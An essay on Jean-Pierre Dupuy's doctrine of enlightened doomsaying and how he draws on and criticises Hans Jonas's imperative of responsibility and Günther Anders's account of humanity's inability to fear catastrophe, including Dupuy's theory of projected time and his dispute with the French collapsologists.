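# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's readings of Hans Jonas and Günther Anders

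## What Jonas and Anders argued about technology and the end of humanity

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French philosopher who taught at the École Polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford University. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people fail to prevent foreseeable disasters because they do not believe what they know, and that to avert a disaster, they should treat it as part of a fixed future. He calls this doctrine enlightened doomsaying and based it largely on the work of two German Jewish thinkers, Hans Jonas and Günther Anders.

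Jonas (1903–1993) and Anders (1902–1992) were friends, and both studied under Martin Heidegger in the 1920s. Anders, whose family name was Stern, met his first wife, Hannah Arendt, in Heidegger's seminar, as Robert Bellafiore notes in Compact. Both left Germany in 1933. Jonas later fought in the British army and taught for many years at the New School in New York. Anders fled to Paris, moved to the United States three years later and settled in Vienna in 1950, according to *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey's (2026) review of Anders's main book.

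### Jonas's imperative of responsibility

Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979, and the English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, followed in 1984. The German title is a reply to *The Principle of Hope*, Ernst Bloch's defence of utopian thinking. As Sève (1990) explains in *Hans Jonas et l'éthique de la responsabilité*, Jonas begins with a historical claim. People used to assume, rightly or wrongly, that their tools affected nature only superficially and that each generation would find the earth much as the last one had. The scale of modern technology and the accumulation of its effects have ended that assumption. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. People repair the damage from one technique with another, which does new damage, and nobody chose or controls the growth that results.

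Jonas bases duty on what people are able to do, whereas older ethics mostly held them to account for what they had done. He argues that anyone who has the power to destroy the conditions of human life has, for that reason alone, a duty to preserve them. The duty is one-sided, since people who do not yet exist owe us nothing. His model for it is the newborn child, whose helplessness obliges any adult present to help, whether or not the adult does so.

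Jonas words the new duty in four ways, which Dinneen (2014) quotes in English in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. The first requires that the effects of an action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine life", by which Jonas means authentically human life on earth. The second puts this negatively, forbidding effects that would destroy the future possibility of such a life. The third, and bluntest, is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In the fourth, Jonas tells us to include the future wholeness of humanity among the objects of our present will. The word "genuine" matters because Jonas would count it as a failure if humanity survived only as a remnant scraping by on a ruined planet, or as a species that biotechnology had altered past recognition.

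Obeying this imperative requires knowledge that nobody has, because the effects of the technology always extend further than anyone can forecast. Jonas's answer is what he calls the heuristics of fear, a method of discovery based on his view that people learn what they value by seeing it under threat: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Someone who recoils at the thought of human beings redesigned in a laboratory learns something about what is worth keeping in human beings as they are. Jonas holds that a moral principle found this way can be certain even when the imagined future is only possible.

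It follows for Jonas that we have a duty to form an image of distant harm and a second, harder duty to let that image affect us. In Thomas Hobbes's political theory, fear of violent death needs no encouragement because the danger is one's own. But nobody alive will share the fate of people born centuries from now, so Jonas says we must educate ourselves to feel "a spiritual sort of fear" on their behalf. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, objects that this fear was supposed to move people to do their duty, yet only those who already accept the duty will make the effort to become afraid. Jonas partly answers this in a later text, where the fear we adopt on purpose opens us to a less voluntary remorse, felt in advance, towards the people we are going to harm. This reply helps with readers who are already half persuaded but does little for the rest.

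Jonas also speculated that an ecological crisis might call for a tyranny, even one that deceived its subjects for their own good, and some critics have called him an authoritarian for it. Dinneen reads these pages as Jonas applying the heuristics of fear to his own readers, showing them the regime they may end up with so that they will restrain themselves while they still can. This reading is charitable, but it fits Jonas's method.

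Jonas's rule for choosing among the good and terrible futures we can imagine is to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He argues that nearly every action puts other people's interests at some risk, which morality tolerates within limits. But nobody may gamble all of those interests except to prevent a supreme evil, because people can live without the highest good but not with the highest evil. Some wars might pass that test, Sève explains, but a hazardous technology that would only make comfortable lives more comfortable does not. Jonas rejects the optimist's defence that the good outcome is likelier or that engineers will fix whatever goes wrong. He replies that a loss of this kind is irreversible, that fixes are often partial and create problems of their own, and that no one can count on rescue every time.

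From there, Jonas argues that when humanity itself is at stake, we should decide as if a doubtful but possible outcome were certain. This is the step that matters most for Dupuy. In ordinary choices, people weigh a loss by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a house counts about as much as losing a thousandth of its value, and a large enough gain makes up for it. Jonas rejects this weighing for humanity, because his axiom is that neither its existence nor its essence may ever become a stake "in the hazards of action". If no gain could justify the bet, the odds don't affect whether we should take it, and we may as well reason as if we were sure to lose.

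Jonas treats the loss as certain only for the purpose of making a decision. As Gillouard stresses, he held that the catastrophe remains avoidable until it happens, and he thought it irresponsible to declare it inevitable too early. His rule works when the choice is between a dangerous project and leaving the project alone, but it gives no guidance when leaving it alone might be fatal too.

### Why there should be human beings at all

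All this assumes that humanity ought to continue, and Jonas thinks that claim needs an argument. Kant's moral law does not provide one, because it is a test of consistency, and a generation could consistently prefer its own pleasures to having any successors. People who will never exist cannot complain about that choice either. Jonas therefore turns to metaphysics, against what he calls two modern dogmas: that there is no metaphysical truth, and that no "ought" follows from what is.

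Jonas starts with metabolism. An organism stays alive by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, always under threat of death, and Jonas sees in this a kind of preference for being over non-being. On this view, purpose existed in nature long before people did. He then takes it as an axiom that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". For Jonas, only human beings can take responsibility, for one another and for other living things, and their first duty is to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist.

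Jonas's argument rests mostly on the axiom, and he knew it was open to challenge. In an endnote he concedes that it "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Dinneen takes the note as a sign that Jonas was writing out of political urgency more than philosophical certainty. Sève adds that finding purposes in nature does not by itself oblige anyone to endorse them. A reader who didn't care whether the universe contained any purposes would have no reason to accept the axiom. Few readers are that indifferent, however, and the two duties and the rule about forecasts assume only that readers want humanity to continue.

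### Anders on the bomb and the missing fear

Hiroshima had led Anders to the problem more than twenty years earlier. The news of 6 August 1945 left him unable to write about the bomb until 1952 or 1953. In a text that Aphelis reprints in part, he recalled that his first attempt was little more than a confession that he could not imagine what had happened. The finished essay, "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", closes the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced the first full English translation, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, for December of that year.

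In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) reports that he looked for anxiety in proportion to the hydrogen bomb and found less than a flu epidemic would cause. People in the mid-1950s often spoke of an "age of anxiety", and he proposed calling the period the age of the inability to fear instead.

His main explanation is what he calls the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire. Making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility are separate faculties, and each has a limit beyond which it stops registering any increase. Anders writes that we can murder thousands, perhaps imagine ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. Fear is limited in the same way. A person can fear his own death, but feeling the death-fear of ten others is already too much for him, and he cannot respond emotionally to the thought of the apocalypse at all.

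Anders denies that this is only the familiar difference between abstract thought and concrete perception, because destroying a city is not abstract thought and picturing its destruction is not perception. He does not think the gap is a defect in itself, since faculties with different functions can be expected to differ in reach. It becomes a problem when they differ so much that they no longer have the same object. He tells of a bomber pilot who was interviewed after a mission. Asked what he had been thinking about during the flight, the pilot said he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

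The gap between knowing and grasping bears most directly on Dupuy. Anders says that everybody knows what a nuclear war would do, but that this kind of knowledge is closer to ignorance than to understanding. People even cry "I know, I know!" to avoid having to know any more. Rank and expertise don't help, he argues, so the people who control the apocalypse are incompetent to do so. Bellafiore sees the same gap today in employees of AI companies who warn that the systems they are building could threaten human existence.

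Anders's numbers are illustrations, not measurements. In his introduction, he defends exaggeration as a method for showing things that would otherwise be too faint to see. His numbers are meant to show only that people can expand their production at will, their imagination much less, and their feelings hardly at all.

These limits have presumably always existed, so Anders adds historical causes for the blindness of his own time, starting with belief in progress. Christians who expected the Last Judgement had practice in fearing an end. People who believe that history gets better by itself see anything bad as something that has not improved yet, and they expect improvement to go on forever, so they can hardly conceive of a "bad end". Anders thinks this habit still shapes people who stopped believing in progress long ago. He finds it even in American cemeteries, where undertakers make up the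 dead to look alive.

The other historical cause is modern work. Employees carry out their part of a process whose purpose is not their concern, and they learn to be conscientious instead of having a conscience. Anders calls this condition, in which doing and being driven can't be told apart, "mediality". It dulls perception as well as morals, because people soon stop taking in what they cannot affect. He writes that thousands of Germans probably did know about the extermination camps but never took the knowledge in, because acting on it was out of the question from the start.

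Dawsey, who reviews the translation as a Marxist, complains that Anders replaces class conflict with a failure common to the whole species and leaves out capital and competition. The criticism is fair to Anders's idea of the gap, but less fair to his pages on work, where he blames the way large firms organise labour, in the West as in the East. But those pages raise a difficulty for his remedy, which is to exercise the imagination. If people stay blind to whatever they cannot influence, this will not achieve much until they have some influence.

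Anders's remedy is to train the moral imagination, which he calls the decisive moral task of the day. He wants people to attempt "moral stretching exercises", forcing imagination and feeling beyond their usual range until they match what human beings can do. He gives no instructions because he thinks none are possible. He describes only the moment before the exercise begins, when a person recites to himself what he has so far failed to imagine, as though calling across a chasm to faculties left on the other side. Anders admits that this sounds like mysticism and may not work. If the capacity to feel is rigid, he concedes, the situation is hopeless, but he refuses to assume that it is rigid before anyone has tried to stretch it.

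Anders thinks we must stretch our sense of time in the same way. A reader in 1956 could think of 1967 as the future, but the year 2500 was too remote to picture, even though bomb tests could already harm the people who would live then. He wants us to greet the unborn as neighbours. In later writings on the atomic age, which The Brooklyn Rail quotes at length, he turns this advice into a command: "Have the courage to be afraid."

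Jonas could have written that sentence. He cites Anders only once in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, but Gillouard argues that the influence was decisive and that Jonas was trying to find a way out of the impasses Anders had described. They differ over how readily people feel fear. Jonas set nuclear war aside as the easier case because he believed ordinary fear would help reason there, and he reserved his educated fear for the slow damage of production, consumption and population growth. Anders had examined the nuclear case and found hardly any fear. If Anders was right, Jonas's second duty may require more feeling than people have, and it will fail them worst where the disaster is largest. Dupuy starts from this contrast between Jonas's duty to fear and Anders's explanation of why we fail to feel it.

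## Dupuy's objections to Jonas's appeal to fear

### What Dupuy accepts

Dupuy is a follower of Jonas as well as a critic. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk he gave at Stanford in 2005, he credits Jonas with explaining why people need a new ethics for their dealings with the future. Jonas called it an *Ethik für die Zukunft*, which Dupuy explains as an ethics for the sake of the future, rather than the ethics people may have later. In *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), he counts as an "ethics of the future" any ethics that makes it an absolute imperative to preserve a future in which humanity can live.

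Dupuy also accepts the problem Jonas starts from. When technology can do enormous damage, we have to judge our choices by their consequences, which means foreseeing them. But the processes that make the consequences so large also make them impossible to foresee. We seem to have an urgent obligation that we cannot meet, yet nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. Dupuy denies that more research would solve this problem. An ecosystem can absorb abuse for a long time and then change abruptly past some threshold, so the warning comes only when it is too late. Technical systems can amplify a small early accident into a course that looks like fate to the people inside them. Some forecasts also make themselves false, since a financial bubble would burst at once if investors knew when it was going to burst.

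Jonas held that there is no ethics without metaphysics, and Dupuy calls this a credo he shares. But Jonas used metaphysics to argue that humanity ought to exist, while Dupuy uses it to ask what kind of thing the future is.

When Dupuy wrote his book, "precaution" was the respectable word in France for caution about technology. Under the precautionary principle, as worded in French environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures to prevent grave and irreversible damage at an acceptable cost. In *Les rêves de la raison* (2004), Dupuy says he judged the fight over this word lost and retreated to another, "catastrophism". Moderate supporters of precaution used that term to dismiss Jonas's disciples as irrational, and he set out to make it respectable. He later admitted that he also had a taste for provocation.

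Economists assign a subjective probability to anything they do not know, so in practice precaution goes back to weighing costs against benefits, which Jonas had refused to do where humanity was at stake. Talk of risk also leaves out half of what worried Jonas. A risk, as Dupuy defines it, needs a possible harm, some degree of likelihood and a population whose losses one can add up. Dupuy remarks that nobody today could obtain a moratorium on research by arguing that it would change our image of the human person, which is the kind of loss Jonas had in mind when he wrote of "genuine" human life.

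Dupuy thinks probability is a poor guide to moral judgement as well. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, a person who bets on black has bet correctly even when a white ball comes out. But when a drunk driver skids across a pedestrian crossing, we judge him differently if he kills a child than if the crossing is empty, although he took the same risk. Dupuy borrows this idea of moral luck from the philosopher Bernard Williams and applies it to humanity's choice of technological development. We can already know that people will judge that choice by how it turns out, and Dupuy thinks anticipating their judgement justifies catastrophism.

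### Knowing without believing

Dupuy objects to precaution mainly because it treats uncertainty as the reason people fail to act. He thinks they fail to act because they cannot believe the worst will happen. He points out that before anyone spoke of precaution, governments waited for disasters to strike rather than practising prevention. He cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community recognises a danger only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. In his view, we do not believe in the largest dangers because admitting them would mean questioning much of what we call progress, and scientific uncertainty is at most an alibi.

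Dupuy's chief example comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Until the First World War began, Bergson thought of a war with Germany as "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". He was shaken when he learned on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily the war had passed from an abstract idea into reality. A war he had been unable to believe in already seemed simple and familiar.

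Dupuy explains this with Bergson's remark that an artist creates the possibility of a work at the same time as the work itself. He extends the idea to destruction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some people said that the worst horror had now become possible, as though it had not been possible the day before. If disasters work like this, anyone who wants to prevent one must believe in it while it still seems impossible. If they succeed, it will go on seeming impossible, so their efforts will look like a waste.

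Dupuy's first objection to Jonas, in the passage of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* that Gillouard quotes, is that fear of the catastrophe has no deterrent force. He writes that the heuristics of fear, Jonas's method of learning from imagined disaster, is no ready-made solution: "it is the problem". According to Gillouard, Dupuy thinks Jonas assumed too quickly that people who accept a duty to be moved by their descendants' fate will come to feel something, and that they will not feel it while they regard the catastrophe as one possibility among several. The psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel also finds it naive to expect that turning fear into a duty will move anyone. By 2010, Dupuy was saying that "concern for future generations" has no psychological plausibility.

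This is partly unfair to Jonas, who made the fear a duty because he did not expect it to come by itself. But he thought it was absent because the danger was distant, and Bergson's story supports Dupuy here. The war was about to begin and threatened Bergson's own country, yet he could not believe in it. If people can disbelieve a danger that close, bringing the distant future nearer in imagination may not be enough. Still, this is one man's recollection of his own state of mind. It shows that someone can know a thing without believing it, but it does not show that fear never deters.

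Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, also defends Jonas. When the climate activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 "I want you to panic", she might have meant that panic fits the facts, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson thinks she was also demanding that her listeners feel the fear, and finds the same demand in Jonas alongside the three more familiar claims. To explain how fear can be demanded, Ferguson draws on Aristotle, who described fear as a pain that comes from imagining a future evil and held that imagining is at least partly up to us. For example, a driver who once nearly crashed at an intersection can deliberately recall the moment when approaching it again. On this reading, Jonas asks us to do something similar for people who are not yet born, and we are able to do it.

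If Ferguson is right, Dupuy cannot refute the duty to fear just by showing that fear does not deter. We might owe our descendants some fear whether or not it does them any good, much as people feel they owe grief to the dead. But Jonas also wanted fear to move people to act. He wrote that an "arc of sentiment" must bridge the gap between seeing that a duty is valid and acting on it. Dupuy's objection still applies to this use of fear.

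Gillouard notes that Jonas compared the pity we can feel for doomed descendants with the pity that a tragedy arouses. Theatre audiences feel for characters who they know never existed, so Dupuy is wrong if he thinks that feeling always requires belief. But audiences do not act on their pity, during the play or after it. Dupuy could accept the comparison and say that we behave the same way towards future generations.

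Dupuy's own later writing is harder to reconcile with the claim that fear has no force. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he attacks the French "collapsologists", writers who predict the breakdown of industrial civilisation, partly because they add to a panic that the expectation of catastrophe is already causing. People who panic about a disaster presumably believe in it. Ferguson raises the same danger against Jonas, who gives little guidance on how to keep fear from turning into paralysis, despair or stubborn denial. So the first objection holds for people who know the facts and remain unmoved, but not for everyone, and frightened people may need a different remedy. Ferguson also suspects that Jonas was relying on armchair psychology when he said that only feeling can sway the will. The same criticism applies to Dupuy's flat statement that fear does not deter.

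### Jonah and Jonas

Dupuy's second objection is about logic. Jonas wrote that people make a prophecy of doom to keep it from coming true, and that it would be the height of injustice to mock them later because the worst did not happen. He added that their blunder may be their merit. Dupuy concludes that successful prophets of doom are false prophets, because to be effective they must publicly announce a future that they know their own words will prevent.

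As Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the English edition of Dupuy's book, one chapter is titled "Predicting the Future in Order to Change It (Jonah vs. Jonas)". In French, the biblical prophet and the German philosopher are both called Jonas. God orders Jonah to warn the people of Nineveh of their coming punishment. Jonah first runs away, but later obeys and announces that the city will fall in forty days. The people repent, and God spares them. On Dupuy's interpretation, which Shores (2022) retells in *Diabolical Diagramming*, Jonah fled because he foresaw that his prophecy would prevent the event it predicted and so make him a false prophet.

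In a passage that Patheos quotes in *The Jonah Paradox*, Dupuy says he named a series of paradoxes after the prophet Jonah and Hans Jonas because they faced the same dilemma of having to speak of a disaster as inevitable so that it would not occur. Jonah ran away from the prospect of being wrong, whereas Jonas thought being wrong might be to a prophet's credit.

For Dupuy, giving the prophet credit does not solve the problem, because the prophet is trying to change the future, which Dupuy calls a "logical and metaphysical impossibility". Suppose a prophet says on Monday that a flood will drown the town on Thursday, and the townspeople build a dyke and stay dry. Their dyke helped to cause the dry Thursday, but that was the only Thursday there ever was, so the prophet's statement was false. What we do now brings the future about, but it can't change the future, because there is no earlier version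 to change. Dupuy likes a remark by a policeman in Philip K. Dick's story "Minority Report", whose unit stops criminals just before they commit their crimes: it isn't the future if you prevent it from happening.

Dupuy objects that Jonas worked out a metaphysics of value but not one of time. Jonas never explained how a future could be certain enough to announce and still open enough to prevent. According to Gillouard, Jonas relied on the traditional view of time, in which the future is open and would have been different if people had acted differently. Dupuy calls this view "occurring time" in English.

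In his 2005 talk, Dupuy makes a more general criticism of "our current, implicit metaphysics of temporality", without naming Jonas. He says that because we believe we are free, we think a sentence like "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. We conclude that the future is not real, and therefore that "there is nothing in it that we should fear". He calls the step from free will to an unreal future a fallacy, but leaves the proof to his book. If he is right, his two objections have the same source, because we cannot fear a future we regard as unreal and a prophet has nothing to foretell in it.

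### Whether Jonas needs more than a warning

Dupuy himself gives the best reply to the second objection. Bison Futé is a French service that forecasts road traffic. If it predicts long jams for Saturday morning, enough drivers may leave on Friday to keep the roads clear. Nobody would then call the service a false prophet, because it was telling drivers what would happen if they did not change their plans. Dupuy, who had already used this example in a note to *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), grants in 2020 that such an announcement raises no particular logical or metaphysical problem. He argues that prophets differ from the traffic service because they claim to announce the only future there will be.

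Jonas does not seem to claim that the catastrophe will happen, since he treated it as certain only for the purpose of deciding and objected to calling it inevitable too early. Near the end of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in lines Gillouard quotes, he argues that we learn what was avoidable only after seriously trying to avoid it. He had in mind Marxists, who in his view stopped considering other possibilities because they thought they knew where history was going. Together, these views amount to a warning about where we are heading unless we stop, and such a warning can succeed without having been false. Dupuy finds a contradiction only because he reads Jonas's rule for deciding as a statement about what will happen.

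Dupuy shares some of Jonas's scruples about calling disaster inevitable. He criticises the collapsologist Yves Cochet for writing that the collapse of globalised society is "certain" by about 2030. He argues that such announcements make the disaster more likely by discouraging the people who might prevent it.

He can still reply that warnings do not work. Shores explains that people who picture the future as a set of branches can always believe they are on a harmless one, whatever they do. Shores adds that decades of credible climate warnings from scientists have not affected policy enough. This is a serious point, but it returns to the first objection, and its truth depends more on psychology and politics than on logic.

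There is also a rival explanation for why people heed traffic forecasts more readily than climate warnings. Most drivers have sat in a jam before, and leaving a day early is only a small inconvenience. This fits the inverse principle that Dupuy cites, that people recognise a danger when they think they can do something about it. Cutting emissions is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not yet alive. If climate warnings fail for those reasons, a new theory of time will not by itself make people act on them.

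According to Shores, Dupuy wants a metaphysics to be consistent and useful, but not necessarily true. By that standard, Jonas's failure to discuss time is a serious fault only if a theory of time would persuade people to act when warnings have not. Dupuy therefore has to show how people could regard a catastrophe as fixed in their future and still have a reason to prevent it.

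## The account of time that Dupuy offers in its place

People ordinarily believe that their present actions cause the future and that the future would be different if they acted differently, and they seldom separate these beliefs. Philosophers call the second counterfactual dependence, because it concerns what would have followed from something that did not happen. Gillouard gives the example of a traveller who forgets his ticket and misses his flight, but could have caught the flight if he had remembered the ticket. Dupuy thinks we can keep the first belief and suspend the second, and that this would let us take a future catastrophe seriously.

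### Causing a future that is already fixed

Both beliefs hold in occurring time, Dupuy's name for the ordinary view of time. In his 2005 talk, he draws it as a decision tree in which each choice selects a branch. Prevention belongs to this picture. When a town builds a dyke, the flood it escapes becomes a branch not taken, and it will always be true that the town could have flooded.

In projected time, people treat the future as fixed even though their own actions bring it about. Dupuy draws this as a loop in which people's expectations shape their actions, which then produce the future they expected. There are no alternative futures, so an event that never happens was never possible. Dupuy accepts that prudence in projected time cannot mean prevention, because a prevented danger is one that was possible but did not occur. Shores reports that Dupuy illustrates this with Oedipus, who could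 not escape his fate whatever he or his parents did.

Dupuy's best example, the French planning commission that Pierre Massé ran in the 1960s, shows that this account of time is less fatalistic than it sounds. The economist Roger Guesnerie wrote that French planners used consultation and research to find an attractive image of the future that was credible enough "to trigger the actions that would bring about its own realization". Suppose the planners forecast that France will use a third more steel in five years. If a steelmaker takes that figure as given and builds a new mill, and carmakers take it as given and expand their factories, together they make the forecast true.

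Dupuy calls such a figure a fixed point, meaning an announced future that comes true once people have reacted to the announcement. The planners could not pick any figure they liked, because if they had promised ten times as much steel, nobody would have built the mills. Dupuy remarks in his 2020 article that without this condition, any utopia would do.

The total would have been almost the same whatever one steelmaker did, but it clearly depends on what all the firms do together. Dupuy can accept this because by 2020 he describes the fixed future as a convention that a group adopts. Everyone in the group uses that future as a reference point independent of their actions, while knowing that those actions cause it. Projected time is then a rule for making decisions together, and people's freedom lies in choosing which future to fix on.

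Dupuy also lets the past depend counterfactually on the present. In Shores's example, if someone now in Ankara were in New York instead, they would also have been in or near New York a second ago, although being there now would not have caused that. Similarly, if the firms were going to react differently, planners who understood them would have announced a different figure.

### Why a catastrophe cannot replace the plan

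Dupuy wants the same coordination around a future that nobody desires. Adapting Guesnerie's definition, he first tries an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent that future. But then the loop doesn't close, because a successful warning refutes the prophet's announcement, whereas a successful plan confirms the planners'. This is the paradox Dupuy found in Jonas.

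Announcing safety does not work either. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who observed that people who take peace for granted behave carelessly and so lead us into war.

A small calculation, not Dupuy's own, illustrates the difficulty and a way out. Suppose that people told that disaster is coming take such thorough precautions that it almost never comes, while people told that they are safe take none, and it comes. Both announcements are false. Now let the announcement give the disaster a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and let the danger left after people react be 1/(1 + 9900*w*).

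| Weight announced | Danger left after people react |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | about 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | about 0.002 |
| 1 | about 0.0001 |

The prophet's announcement comes true only if it gives the disaster a weight of 0.01. If the weight is smaller, people relax too much and the danger is greater than the prophet said, while a larger weight makes them take more care and so reduces the danger below what was announced. If the prophet leaves the disaster out altogether, it is bound to happen.

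Dupuy's own repair takes the same form. He adds "barring an accident" to his adapted definition, in which the image of the future should trigger the actions that would block its realisation. The accident keeps the catastrophe in the future, and the catastrophe's presence there makes people careful enough to avoid it almost entirely. In 2005 he gives the accident a very small probability, ε. He then says that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because there is a probability ε that it will not work. That would be a tautology in ordinary time, but he denies that it is one in projected time, because there the statement fails when ε is zero. With no accident in the future, nothing would deter anyone.

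The calculation also raises two difficulties for Dupuy. First, he wants the weight to be as small as possible, but a small weight can be a fixed point only if people react strongly to it. To lower the fixed point from one in a hundred to one in a million, the 9,900 in the formula would have to rise to roughly a trillion. Second, such a strong reaction to so small a weight conflicts with Dupuy's starting observation that people can't believe in catastrophes they have every reason to expect.

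The other difficulty is that people may despair. The formula depends on people working harder against doom the more certain it is, but Dupuy also holds, with Jaspers, that those who think a war is certain help to bring it about. If people give up when they hear that doom is certain, a prophecy that gives doom a weight of 1 also comes true. Self-consistency is then not enough, because the prophet has to choose between a fixed point that saves people and one that destroys them. Dupuy appears to see this, since he remarks that the discouragement the collapse theorists spread helps their own prophecy come true.

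### From a probability to a weight

In 2005, Dupuy compared ε to a probability in quantum mechanics and described the fixed point as a superposition of two states, the catastrophe and its absence. In 2020 he kept the superposition but said that such a future cannot be given probabilities, because a probability presupposes an "or" (either the disaster happens or it does not), while a necessary future contains only "and". He also said that taking the analogy with physics further would cause too many problems. He still used the word "indeterminacy", his translation of Werner Heisenberg's *Unbestimmtheit*. The German word can refer to a gap in our knowledge or to a feature of things, and Dupuy meant a feature of the future.

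Dupuy models such an announcement on the title of Philip K. Dick's "Minority Report". When the judges of the US Supreme Court disagree, the court publishes the dissenting opinion along with the ruling. A prophecy of doom should work similarly, he writes, announcing that we avoid the disaster while letting the disaster show through like a watermark.

Dropping the probability makes Dupuy more consistent. People who hear of a one per cent chance go back to thinking of the future as branching and can weigh the odds against the cost of precautions, which is what he objected to in the precautionary principle. But the calculation above relied on the announced weight and the remaining danger being the same kind of number, so that one could check whether they matched. The 2020 article asks for a "vanishing or infinitesimal" weight in the case of a world nuclear war, but Dupuy doesn't explain what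 the weight measures, so the two can no longer be compared.

Gillouard doubts that the superposition achieves anything. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, Dupuy described the catastrophe as an improbable fate that constant vigilance can put off indefinitely. Gillouard replies that if we can put it off forever, we may never suffer it. We are then back to imagining one future in which it strikes and another in which it never does, and this choice of futures stopped people from taking Jonas's warnings seriously.

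Dupuy had anticipated the point in 2005. He said that the accident is already written into time, "rather like a slip of the pen", and is not one of two paths leading from a fork. On this view, nobody can settle on the safe future, because no future is free of the accident. This changes what people are asked to picture, but it matters only if they behave differently as a result, and Dupuy offers no evidence that they do. Many listeners would probably take "the future includes the catastrophe, with a tiny weight" to mean "it probably won't happen".

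### Certain and necessary catastrophes

Dupuy's disagreement with the French collapse theorists depends on a distinction between certainty, which is a state of knowledge, and necessity, which he treats as a property of events. A necessary event is one that cannot fail to happen. An event can be necessary even if nobody is certain of it. For example, a coin that has landed under a cup is already heads or tails, but nobody who hasn't looked can be certain which.

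He adds that events become necessary only in retrospect. A catastrophe may not happen, but if it does, it becomes true that it was always going to happen. He therefore proposes that we imagine ourselves after the catastrophe, looking back on it as both necessary and improbable, without claiming to know that it will happen.

Pablo Servigne, a French agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens, a Belgian environmental adviser, founded the collapsology movement with a book in 2015. Gillouard quotes their statement that collapse is certain and therefore not tragic, because saying so opens the possibility of avoiding its catastrophic consequences. Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, went further, setting a date of about 2030 and writing that people could now alter the course of the collapse only marginally.

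Dupuy accuses these writers of confusing the certain with the necessary. He also complains that they credit him with the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they believe it is certain. He calls this idea absurd, because if the catastrophe is certain, there is nothing left to do.

This is a fair criticism of Cochet, but less fair to Servigne and Stevens. They define collapse as a process that ends with most people unable to get water, food, housing or energy at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law. They think the process is certain but that people can still soften its effects, which leaves plenty to do. Dupuy is also partly to blame for the confusion, since he subtitled *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("when the impossible is certain").

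Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, conclude that the dispute between Dupuy and the collapse theorists is "largely unfounded". They argue that the theorists misunderstood Dupuy when they borrowed from him and that he misunderstood their work when he rejected it. They examine what each side assumes a catastrophe to be, and sketch an alternative based on the distinction that Gaston Berger, a founder of French futures studies, drew between events and situations. An event lies ahead and may or may not happen, but people can already be in a bad situation and still make it better or worse. If collapse is a situation, being certain of it need not discourage anyone.

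Dupuy could answer that the choice of words still affects what people do. Gillouard, who doesn't share his theory, thinks the prospect of imminent collapse leads people to prepare themselves, their families and small self-sufficient communities, and to neglect those already suffering. *Theories of Global Collapse*, a 2022 essay, defends these theories because they have inspired many different visions of life after capitalism and oil. Both observations may be right, since a person can have rich ideas about life after a collapse and do nothing to prevent it.

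But certainty does not always make people give up. Gillouard's counterexample is the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that the social machine of her time would collapse but went on writing and working against oppression until she died.

### Slow disasters

Gillouard also argues that Dupuy's method suits sudden accidents better than gradual harm. A nuclear disaster may start with a single error, which vigilant people can try to put off. Dupuy knows this kind of danger well. *Time and catastrophe (2023)*, a published conversation with him, notes that he was the first chair of the ethics committee of France's nuclear safety authority. Climate change, however, results from the everyday operation of a whole industrial system, so there is no single error to postpone.

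Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, gives an indirect answer without mentioning Gillouard. He argues that a slow-motion catastrophe may end in a sudden collapse, and that people may feel safest just before it. He borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a country permanently covered in fog. The country has ponds, lakes and oceans, and a sailor cannot see the far shore until it is a day away. The sizes of these waters follow what Mandelbrot called a fractal distribution, in which very large ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict.

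As a numerical example of the fable, suppose that among waters that take at least a given number of days to cross, half take at least twice that long. After three days without seeing land, the sailor has an even chance of spending at least three more days at sea, and after thirty days, at least thirty more. The longer he sails, the further off he can reasonably expect the shore to be, so he expects it to be furthest away just before it appears.

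Dupuy thinks the fraudster Bernard Madoff was in this position. Each new client gave Madoff more reason to expect others, though he knew his scheme had to collapse. Dupuy sees the same pattern in climate policy, where the UN's climate panel has been saying for many years that a few years remain to act. He concludes that optimists should be catastrophists because of their optimism.

This is a good answer where gradual change leads to a threshold, as Dupuy believes it does in ecosystems. The fable shows that the sailor cannot tell from his confidence when he is about to arrive. It does not show that the shore is close, and most of the time he is right to expect a long voyage.

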